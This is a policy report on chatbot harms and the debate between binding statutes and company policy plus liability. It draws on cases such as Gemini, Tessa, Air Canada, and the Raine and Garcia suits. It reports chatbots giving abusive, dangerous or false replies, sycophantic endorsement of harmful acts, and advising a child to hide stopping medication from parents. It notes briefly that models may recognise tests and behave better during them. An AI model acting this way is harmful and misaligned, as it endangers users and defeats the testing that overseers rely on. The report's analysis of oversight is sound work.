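# Oversight and Ethical Guidelines for AI Chatbots: Whether They Protect Users and Sustain Public Trust

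## Chatbot failures and the kinds of oversight

An AI chatbot is a product that converses with users through a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue the text it is given. People use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for help with homework, legal questions, medical worries and loneliness. Some of these conversations have ended in harm, and people usually respond by calling for stricter oversight and for ethical guidelines, meaning rules on how a chatbot should treat its users. Providers, the companies that offer chatbots to the public (some laws call them "operators"), often have such guidelines already. The dispute is mostly about who should write them and what should happen to a provider whose chatbot breaks them.

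A case from November 2024 shows the difficulty. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the problems of aging adults. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, the chatbot described him as a burden on society and ended its message with "Please die. Please." *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024) dates the exchange to November 13. Google replied that language models sometimes give nonsensical responses, that this one violated its policies, and that "we've taken action to prevent similar outputs from occurring." Information Age carried a further statement in which Google said the message appeared to be isolated and that it was preventing users from sharing or continuing that one conversation while it investigated. Some Reddit users suspected that someone had manipulated Gemini into the reply.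 Reddy denied provoking it, and Google did not answer specific questions about whether manipulation could produce such a message.

Google may well have fixed the fault, but nobody outside the company could tell. To believe such a statement, an outsider would at least want to know what Google changed, how it tested the change, and whether anyone later received a similar message. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, files a new case as a "variant" of an old one if the causes, the harms and the AI system are the same. From here on, this report uses "repeat incident" to mean a failure of the same kind in the same provider's product after the provider said it had acted. That last condition makes the term narrower than "variant" in one respect. A repeat incident is the plainest evidence against a claimed fix. It bears on trustworthiness, meaning whether a product deserves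 trust, which can differ from whether people do trust it.

### What a chatbot product consists of

At the center is the model, which consists of billions of numbers that training has adjusted. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the conversation so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If *c* is everything in the conversation up to that point, the probability of a reply with tokens x₁ to xₙ is

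P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Two consequences matter for oversight. Because the draw is random, the same question can get a different answer each time it is asked. Every earlier message is also part of *c*, so a safe answer at the start of a conversation does not guarantee a safe answer to the same question three hundred messages later.

No one can read every possible reply in advance. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of just 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the readable ones are still far too many to review. Reading the program code helps little, because no line of it corresponds to "do not insult the student." Testers can only sample conversations and estimate how often things go wrong, and rare failures still reach people. A fault that appears once in a million replies would appear a thousand times a day in a product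 that gives a billion replies a day.

Several further layers surround the model. Hidden instructions are text that the provider places ahead of the user's first message to set the chatbot's tone, its role and the subjects it should avoid. A provider can rewrite them without retraining the model. Filters are separate programs that score messages for categories such as self-harm and block those above a threshold. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its filter had failed to block some content because it underestimated the content's severity. A lower threshold would catch more of this content but would also block more harmless conversation.

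Users get different versions of a chatbot depending on their account settings. OpenAI applies stronger filtering to minors and to people who have not logged in. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced parental controls and a system that sends sensitive conversations to a different model. A month later, OpenAI (2025) described plans to predict whether a user is under 18 and to direct minors to a more protected version. Such prediction is one form of age assurance, which covers any method of establishing or estimating age, from an app-store signal to an identity document. A small team of OpenAI staff also reviews conversations in which a user appears to be planning to hurt someone else.

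Each of these measures is a safeguard, a general term for anything meant to prevent or limit harm. A provider can change any of them at any time, so a test result applies only to the product as it was when tested.

### Four kinds of failure

Gemini's message to Reddy was abusive output, meaning content that attacks or degrades a person. So were the sexual images of real people generated by xAI's chatbot, Grok, which the section on enforcement covers. The problem is older than ChatGPT. Microsoft unveiled an experimental chatbot, Tay, on a Wednesday in March 2016. By that Friday, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016), the company's head of research was apologizing for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets."

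Dangerous advice can be harder to recognize than abuse because it can look harmless to everyone except the person it endangers. Researchers built Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, with money from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit. The version they tested could only choose among prewritten replies, so a clinician could have read every one. Then Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that generated new text. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass's founder said NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the organization and that it would have refused. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled for years with an eating disorder, tried Tessa and received weight-loss tips, including a recommended calorie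 deficit. NEDA took the chatbot down within a day of receiving her screenshots.

One warning had come in October 2022, when the head of another eating-disorder organization complained about Tessa's talk of "healthy" and "unhealthy" snacks. The wording soon disappeared. Cass attributed it to the prewritten script, but the psychologist who had helped lead the research team denied that her team wrote it. Early in 2023 Cass corrected another answer, this time from the generative feature. Correcting individual answers did not fix the underlying problem, which was that users were talking to a different product from the one the researchers had studied.

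False information from a chatbot harms people when they act on it. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot, which indicated that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The reply linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt went to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, found negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission." Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air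 Canada never disclosed what kind of software it was using, but the ruling did not depend on this, because a company is responsible for the information on its website whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in 2023 to help business owners with local rules, gave wrong answers about the law. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found answers suggesting that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that the city was keeping the chatbot online while Mayor Eric Adams promised repairs. Officials added a disclaimer, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would take. It stayed up until early 2026. By then, according to The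 Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a new mayor was looking for savings, and a member of his transition team had seen the old reporting. Press scrutiny contributed to the closure, but the closure came almost two years after the reporting, when the city also faced a budget gap.

Some harm builds up over long conversations and may not be apparent in any single message. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that over several months ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about methods of suicide and discouraged him from letting his family see the danger he was in. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with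 more than 90 percent confidence. According to the complaint, the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week by April, but no safeguard ever stopped a conversation.

The complaint also alleges that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse such discussions with one to let users "feel heard and understood" and not to end the conversation. It further alleges that in February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and substituted an instruction to take extra care.

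OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described serious risk factors going back years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively.

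The chatbot could have made the hundred referrals and still given the alleged encouragement. A crisis referral directs a user at risk to a hotline, clinician or trusted person, but much more harmful replies can follow it. OpenAI acknowledged this pattern on the day the parents filed suit, writing that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions." The family's lawyers cite test results that fit this pattern. GPT-4o, the model Raine used, scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions when testers posed one question at a time, but 73.5 percent on a multi-turn test, which scores a whole conversation.

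OpenAI has since worked on the weakness. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50 percent in internal tests. It did not give the starting rate, so readers cannot work out how often the model still fails. Raine's lawsuit continues, and is one of 13 cases against the company that a San Francisco judge coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that families were still pressing their claims in December 2026.

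### The ladder of oversight

"Ethical guidelines" can mean anything from a memo to a statute. The forms of oversight, from most to least dependent on the provider's goodwill, are internal policy, voluntary commitments, industry standards, liability in court, and a statute with a regulator.

Internal policies are rules a provider sets for itself, such as those Google cited when it said that Gemini's message broke its policies. Only the provider can enforce them, and it can rewrite them at will, as OpenAI did twice if the Raine complaint is right. Their advantage is speed, because a company that knows its product can change a filter the same afternoon, faster than any legislature could act.

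A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. Customers and journalists enforce it, so they need something definite to check. In September 2025 OpenAI promised parental controls "within the next month," which gave the public a deadline to check. Adams's promise that New York would have the best chatbot system on the globe included nothing that definite. A broken promise that misleads consumers may still lead to court, but the penalty then comes from consumer-protection law.

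Industry standards are guidelines that companies or standards bodies write for a whole trade. OpenAI lists two industry groups, the Frontier Model Forum and the Tech Coalition, among its collaborations. Such a group can expel a member, and a certifier can withhold a certificate, but neither can force a company to stay. Standards carry more weight when a court treats them as evidence of reasonable care or a legislature writes them into law.

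Liability law leaves enforcement to the injured person. Moffatt did not need a chatbot statute because a long-established tort and a screenshot were enough, and the tribunal's order is enforceable through the provincial court. The Raines rely on product liability, negligence and California's unfair competition law, and they want an order for new safeguards as well as damages. In suits like theirs, a company's ethical guidelines become evidence of what it knew and what it chose to do about it. But a court acts only when someone has already been hurt and can afford to sue. The plaintiff must also prove causation, which OpenAI contests in the Raines' case.

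A statute can impose duties before anyone is hurt and give a regulator or prosecutor the power to enforce them. Statutes and liability together make up binding oversight, meaning legal duties that a regulator, prosecutor or court enforces. Many US state laws target companion chatbots, which can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. That definition can include general assistants like ChatGPT. When a statute adopts an ethical guideline, the guideline becomes a content standard, a rule about what a chatbot may say or how it may behave toward users. A statute may also require pre-release testing, which checks a new or changed chatbot for defined harms before the public can use it, or an independent audit, in which an outside body examines whether the provider meets its duties.

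Some statutes require providers to report incidents, events in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, but many cover only serious harm. Reddy was badly frightened, but his sister was sitting next to him and he was not physically injured. Under such a law, Google might never have had to report the message, because it would count as a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

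## The case for binding oversight

The people who want chatbot statutes include bereaved parents, psychiatrists, child-safety groups and state attorneys general. They do not all want the same statute, but most of them rely on some version of five premises:

1. Chatbots cause serious harm, and providers can foresee it.
2. Providers profit from engagement and from releasing quickly, while other people bear much of the cost when something goes wrong.
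3. Users, and above all children, cannot judge for themselves whether a chatbot is safe.
4. The fixes that providers make voluntarily do not hold.
5. Legislators can write rules that a regulator or court can enforce.

Supporters of binding oversight conclude that the law should set minimum protections and require checks that providers meet them. All five premises are at least partly claims of fact, so evidence could disprove them. The conclusion also depends on the value judgment that preventing these harms is worth the rules' drawbacks for people who use chatbots safely.

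### Serious and foreseeable harm

When California's legislature passed a chatbot bill named after their son, Matthew and Maria Raine said in *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, that companies had released these products to children "with vastly inadequate protections." Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the bill's three authors, had already argued in *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, also from Padilla's office, that Adam Raine's death "is not an edge case; it is a warning."

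Nobody has a good count of how often such things happen, so it is unclear whether it was an edge case. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about conversations parents had reported. In one, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. The attorneys general gave no rate, but they called such exchanges "more widespread and far more graphic than any of us would have imagined," according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026).

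Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, and Ramos, a student at Johns Hopkins, collected cases involving about 30 chatbots for Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025). They concede that their evidence is "necessarily anecdotal," and at least one anecdote is wrong. They write that Gemini "agreed with" a student that he was a burden on society, but the student, Vidhay Reddy, had only asked for help with homework. The shorter version, Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), omits this example.

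OpenAI's data suggest that roughly 560,000 of its weekly users may show signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Some of these people would have been ill anyway, so the figure does not measure how much illness chatbots cause. Comparing chatbot users with similar non-users would be much more informative. If neither self-harm nor psychosis were more common among users, the first premise would rest on a small number of terrible cases.

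The evidence that providers could foresee harm is better. In August 2024 OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine began using regularly the next month. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) quotes the report. OpenAI had noticed early testers writing things like "This is our last day together" to the model, and warned that users might form social relationships with it. The company thought these messages appeared benign and called for more study. The report shows that OpenAI foresaw users becoming attached to the model, which falls short of foreseeing a suicide.

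### Why safeguards can lose money

Frances and Ramos write that the "highest priority in all LLM programming has been to maximize user engagement." They cite a marketing guide's page on "referral engagement rate," which is weak support for a claim about how companies train models.

Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence in a March 2026 *Science* study of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's account of the study, chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior by users 49 percent more often than human respondents did. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict and more convinced that they were right. They also trusted such chatbots more and wanted to use them again. Cheng and colleagues call this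 incentive "perverse" because the harmful feature also brings people back.

An invented example shows how the incentive could persist even if nobody at the company wants to hurt anyone. Two rival providers have a million users each. At each provider, a safeguard would cost $1 per user per year and prevent 30 serious injuries a year, each costing the victim $100,000. It would prevent $3 million of harm for $1 million. But customers cannot see the safeguard, because the two chatbots look the same in ordinary use. A provider that pays for it must either charge more and lose customers to its rival, or charge the same and earn less.

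Now suppose that victims recover a tenth of their losses in court. The provider that skips the safeguard saves $1 per user and pays out 30 cents, so it comes out 70 cents ahead, while its users are left $2.70 worse off on average. In general, if customers will not pay for what they cannot see, a provider gains from a safeguard only when

c < λH,

where *c* is the cost of the safeguard, *H* is the harm it would prevent and λ is the share of that harm the provider ends up paying for. Here λ would have to exceed one third. A law could require the safeguard directly, but it could also raise λ through larger damages, or make quality visible through published test results. The example supports a mandate only if these lighter remedies fall short.

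Speed creates a further problem. Suppose the same two providers are about to launch new products in a market worth $100 million. Testing costs $5 million, and an untested launch costs its maker $10 million in scandals and repairs. If both test, or neither does, they split the market evenly. If only one tests, the other launches first and takes $70 million of it. One provider's profit, in millions of dollars, is then:

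| | Rival tests | Rival launches untested |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider tests** | 45 | 25 |
| **Provider launches untested** | 60 | 40 |

Each company earns more by launching without testing, whatever its rival does, so both do it and earn $40 million each. If a rule made both test, each would earn $45 million. The table also leaves out the harm to users, which was Senator Padilla's concern when he said that children "cannot be used as guinea pigs" (PYMNTS, *California Advances Bill Regulating AI Companions Amid Concerns Over Mental Health Issues*).

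It is unclear how closely the real market resembles this. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, announced a ban on users under 18 after several lawsuits, which suggests that litigation and bad publicity can make a provider give up customers. But the ban came after children had died. The premise would be much weaker if providers with better safeguards reliably gained customers because of them.

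### What users can judge

Mothers Against Media Addiction, a campaign group, compared chatbots with cribs and car seats, which must meet safety standards. The comparison is apt in one way, because parents cannot crash-test a car seat and must rely on someone else to do it. A chatbot is harder to judge, since it may answer well for weeks before it fails, and the provider may change it in the meantime. Another supporter of the California bill, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, argued that parents "cannot realistically keep up with every new parental control."

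Disclosure is the usual remedy for uninformed customers, and California has required some disclosures since it passed SB 243, its first companion chatbot law, in 2025. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego School of Law doubts in *SB 1119 and AB 2023* (2026) that they help much. It imagines a chatbot that repeats the required reminder and continues, "I am not a human, but does that matter?" The Assembly committee cites research that supports this concern. Users often know, on reflection, that a companion chatbot is not a person and still find the relationship meaningful.

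The sycophancy study is more troubling here, because its participants put more trust in the chatbots that served them worse. That result would apply to adults too, and Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, asked legislators to extend the bill to all users. Another group, Children Now, proposed grading digital products on how well they support children's development. But if parents who saw such grades moved their children to safer chatbots, the third premise would support labeling more than mandatory safeguards.

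### Voluntary fixes and enforceable rules

Frances and Ramos say that big technology companies "do not rigorously self-regulate." Their example is again Character.AI, which promised new guardrails for minors and suicide-prevention pop-ups in October 2024 but, by their account, still hosted harmful role-play chatbots the following summer. Later sections test the fourth premise against the wider record of promises and repeat incidents. A weaker premise may be enough for the argument, namely that a provider can choose to drop even a fix that works.

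On the fifth premise, legislators have shown that they can write rules, but it is less clear whether anyone can enforce them consistently. California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. An early version barred "excessively sycophantic" replies, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that this was too subjective to apply. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which instead targets "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context." That wording is clearer, but a court will still have to decide when praise is disproportionate.

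TechNet, an industry association, raised a different objection, telling the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that SB 243 was so new that legislators had no record by which to judge it. This is true, and the law's annual reporting does not begin until July 2027, but it also means that nobody can yet show the rules have failed. Evidence that chatbots harm users as often in states with such laws as elsewhere would count heavily against the premise that binding rules protect users.

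### The moderate and strict versions

In the moderate version, providers may offer chatbots to anyone, including children, as long as they take reasonable care. Adam's Law, for example, requires a provider to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and to reasonably mitigate those it identifies. A provider that admits children must also refer those in crisis to help, limit their time by default and accept incident reports from outsiders. Independent auditors check compliance. The 42 attorneys general asked companies to adopt similar measures for adults as well as children, create recall procedures and separate revenue and safety decisions. Under a duty of reasonable care, a harmful reply does not by itself prove that the provider broke the law.

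A strict form of binding oversight puts the burden of proof on the provider. AB 1064, a California bill from 2025, would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, sexually explicit exchanges and other listed conduct. More than two dozen organizations backed it, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors.

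Statistics give some support to Newsom's worry. If testers sample *n* conversations at random and find no failures, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a million conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be about three in a million. A court might read "foreseeably" leniently enough to accept this remaining risk, but a cautious provider could not count on that.

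Frances and Ramos would go further and cover adults. They want chatbots to pass something like the US Food and Drug Administration's process for new drugs, in which a company must show that a drug's benefits clearly outweigh its risks before releasing it to the public. They admit that the agency's existing, optional process for chatbots is so slow that products are obsolete by the time it certifies them. A provider may also want to change its chatbot every week, while an approved drug stays the same. Requiring a new trial for each change would delay all updates, including safety fixes.

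The strict version would also deprive some people of the comfort they find in chatbots during illness or bereavement, a drawback that is easy to overlook. Data alone cannot determine how many people should go without that comfort to prevent one death.

New York has taken a position between the two by banning certain features for minors while leaving the chatbots available. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law in October 2026 prohibiting a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks with a minor. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, warned that several categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

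### Critics who want stronger rules

Some of the sharpest critics of California's laws accept all five premises. KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025) reports that online-safety advocates and the state's pediatricians withdrew their support for SB 243 after amendments that the advocates said weakened it.

The Children's Advocacy Institute opposed the first version of Adam's Law on three grounds. The bill did not ban simulated friendship, which the group considers the gravest danger to children. It counted only "severe" psychological harm, and the group asked whether toy manufacturers are allowed to cause "non-severe burns." It also did not account for the fact that a model might recognize a test and behave better during it, which researchers have documented in models from several leading companies.

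Legislators partly addressed the first objection. The final law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming a special relationship or encouraging emotional reliance. It may still allow a chatbot to simply say "I am your friend." The Institute had offered to support the bill if it followed New York's wording, which bars a chatbot from suggesting any actual relationship with the child.

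The law's definition of psychological harm still includes the word "severe". This matters less than it did, because the law now restricts many specific kinds of harmful reply whether or not severe harm follows. But the definition still determines which harms a provider must look for before release, and the Institute wanted coverage to be broadest there. The law's list of what a risk assessment must contain does not mention models that behave differently when they are being tested.

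### Companies that ask for rules

Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported Adam's Law, saying it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools." By contrast, technology companies and their leaders were launching political action committees to fight state and federal oversight, according to Fortune (2025).

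The race described above gives a provider a legitimate reason to want a rule, since it can test without falling behind if its rivals must test too. Critics suspected a worse motive in early 2026, when OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children. Opponents titled their open letter "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California," and Children Now found "numerous loopholes" in the text. Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026), writing for a group of child-safety and technology-policy organizations, hoped the legislature would produce "more thorough proposals." The sponsors paused the measure, and Adam's Law built on its framework.

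Large providers may also benefit from rules that smaller ones struggle to afford. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, complained that yearly risk assessments and audits would cost its members disproportionately. None of this shows why OpenAI backed the law. Its response to stricter proposals, such as New York's ban on certain features, would be better evidence of its motives than its support for a bill it had months to negotiate.

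## The case for company policies, courts and existing law

Opponents of new chatbot statutes can accept that chatbots have hurt people and still argue that companies can fix their products faster than legislatures can pass laws, and that courts already make companies pay if they don't. New rules also have drawbacks, some of which would fall on the users they are meant to protect. On this view, legislators should have to show what a statute would add to existing law before passing it.

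### Speed

A statute is much harder to change than a chatbot's hidden instructions, and it often sets detailed requirements that suited the products available when it passed. California's SB 243, for example, requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors at least every three hours to take a break, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026). If researchers found that teenagers ignore the reminders, every provider would still have to send them until the legislature amended the law.

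Supporters of binding rules can reply that a duty to take reasonable care does not go out of date in this way. Companies can also weaken safeguards as quickly as they add them, as the Raine family says OpenAI did when it changed its instructions on suicide. A statute can set a minimum and leave companies free to improve on it, though any detail it specifies could become obsolete.

### How a liability claim works

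Providers can act quickly, but they need a reason to, and opponents of new statutes expect liability to supply it. To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the provider owed the user a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that this caused harm for which a court can award damages. In a strict product liability case, the plaintiff must show that the product was defective, and the provider can lose even if it was careful.

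There are two common tests for whether a product is defective. The first is whether it was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. The Raines use this test against ChatGPT, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. The second is whether the company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost.

In theory, liability could work better than a detailed statute. In the earlier example, a safeguard costs $1 per user and prevents $3 of harm. A provider that had to pay for all the harm would adopt this safeguard even if no statute required it. It would also look for safeguards that no legislator had thought of, and skip any that cost more than the harm they prevented.

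In practice, providers pay for only a share of the harm, λ in the earlier formula. This share is roughly the chance that a victim sues, times the chance that the suit succeeds, times the fraction of the loss that the court awards. If one victim in five sues, half of those win, and the winners recover everything, then

λ = 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1.

Damages would have to be ten times the loss to make up for the victims who collect nothing. Punitive damages can be that large, but courts reserve them for especially bad conduct.

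Liability works less well for small losses, because few people would go to a tribunal over C$650.88, as Jake Moffatt did. SB 243 partly solves this by letting an injured person recover at least $1,000 per violation, plus attorney's fees.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. That October she sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that Sewell had become addicted to the app and attached to a chatbot based on the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen.

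In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume Garcia's factual allegations were true and ask whether they would amount to a legal claim. She did not decide whether Character.AI had caused Sewell's death.

The first dispute was whether the defendants had a duty of care. Florida law does not usually hold one person responsible for another's suicide unless they had taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that the defendants had no physical custody of her son. Conway relied on a broader rule that people who create a foreseeable risk to others, and can control it, must take precautions. She held that Garcia had alleged enough to show such a duty.

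The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, which would put it outside product liability law. Courts have generally declined to treat words and ideas as products, even when a plaintiff blames a game or a film for a killing. Conway allowed the product claims only where they concerned the app's design. Garcia had complained, for instance, that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and had characters that imitated human mannerisms. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practicing lawyers, treats this distinction between design and content as critical.

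Law professor Eric Goldman calls the distinction "illusory." In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This is a good objection to the claim about human mannerisms, since a chatbot's mannerisms consist largely of its words. It is weaker against the claim about age checks, because a company can add those without changing the chatbot's replies.

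On causation, Garcia said that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. That was enough for her failure-to-warn claim to survive, but she would have had to prove it at trial. Conway dismissed only one claim outright, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She found that the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and that it was aimed at Sewell when his mother was not present.

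### What courts have done since

The case did not reach a jury. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

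A settlement spares a family a trial and pays them sooner. But a trial might have made the company's internal documents public, and other providers could have learned which design choices a jury considered defective. Opponents of new statutes want courts to regulate providers through case law, but a confidential settlement adds very little to it.

The suits against OpenAI have moved slowly. A San Francisco judge approved coordinating the California cases in February 2026 but put them on hold until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By December there were 33 of them, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported.

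In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to halt a lawsuit that blames ChatGPT in part for a man's killing of his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Courthouse News reported that Seeborg accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law. He ruled on whether the suit should wait for a similar one in state court, so the decision does not indicate who will win.

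In another federal case, a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the court accepts that argument, providers will have much less to fear from lawsuits by people whom their users injure.

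Courts can act quickly when someone identifies a specific danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. Within about a week, a judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). But unlike most future victims of a faulty chatbot, she already knew who the danger was.

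Existing law also protects adults, whom many of the new statutes leave out. The lawyers who sought to coordinate the California cases described five deaths, three of them of adults aged 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Adam's Law and New York's ban on "unsafe" features would not have covered these adults. States can also sue under existing law, and eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Such suits may still lead to new statutes. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, suggests that Florida's earlier suit against the company gives other plaintiffs a playbook and shows legislators what they might prohibit.

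### Harm first, proof later

The most obvious weakness of liability is that a case usually starts only after someone has been hurt. Doe (2025), another mother suing over Character.AI, told the Senate that her autistic teenage son downloaded the app in 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up, and that it subjected him to grooming and psychological abuse. Two years later, she was still in litigation. Liability could have protected her son only by deterring the company beforehand, and at that time no court had ruled that a chatbot could be a defective product.

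Causation is often harder to prove than the injury. Imagine that 10 in every 100,000 people of a certain kind die by suicide each year, and that heavy chatbot use raises this to 14. Chatbots would then cause 4 deaths per 100,000 users. But if a family could show only that their child was one of the 14, the probability that the chatbot was responsible would be 4/14, or about 29 percent. Civil courts generally require more than 50 percent. On statistics alone all 14 families would lose, and the provider would pay nothing for the 4 deaths that it caused. In general, if *r*₀ is the death rate without chatbots and *r*₁ the rate with them, a family with no other evidence needs

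(r₁ − r₀) / r₁ > 1/2,

which means that chatbots would have to more than double the risk.

Families do usually have other evidence, because a chatbot keeps a written record of what it told the user. Someone who blames a chemical for an illness rarely has such a detailed record. The record can also help the defendant. In its defense, OpenAI says ChatGPT urged Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help.

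A statute can make a plaintiff's case easier to prove. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself count as failing to take reasonable care, so the jury does not have to decide what a reasonable company would have done. The plaintiff still has to prove that the violation caused the harm. Four of the eight suits in the California lawyers' motion used this doctrine, according to The Volokh Conspiracy.

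### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits how US governments can restrict speech, and it can apply to damages awards as well as statutes. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that courts had consistently dismissed suits over harmful speech, including speech that plaintiffs blamed for a child's suicide. It also said that Garcia's suit threatened its users' right to receive what the chatbots produced, according to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favors free markets.

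If that argument succeeded in full, it would defeat many lawsuits as well as many statutes, so people who want courts to handle chatbot harms cannot rely on it too heavily.

Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage." The defendants had compared Character.AI with video games and social media, which have First Amendment protection, without explaining why the similarities mattered. Conway also cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who reasoned that when people write a program to remove posts that express a certain view, the program carries out their expressive choice. If they let a language model decide what is hateful, Barrett wrote, it is less clear that any human has made such a choice.

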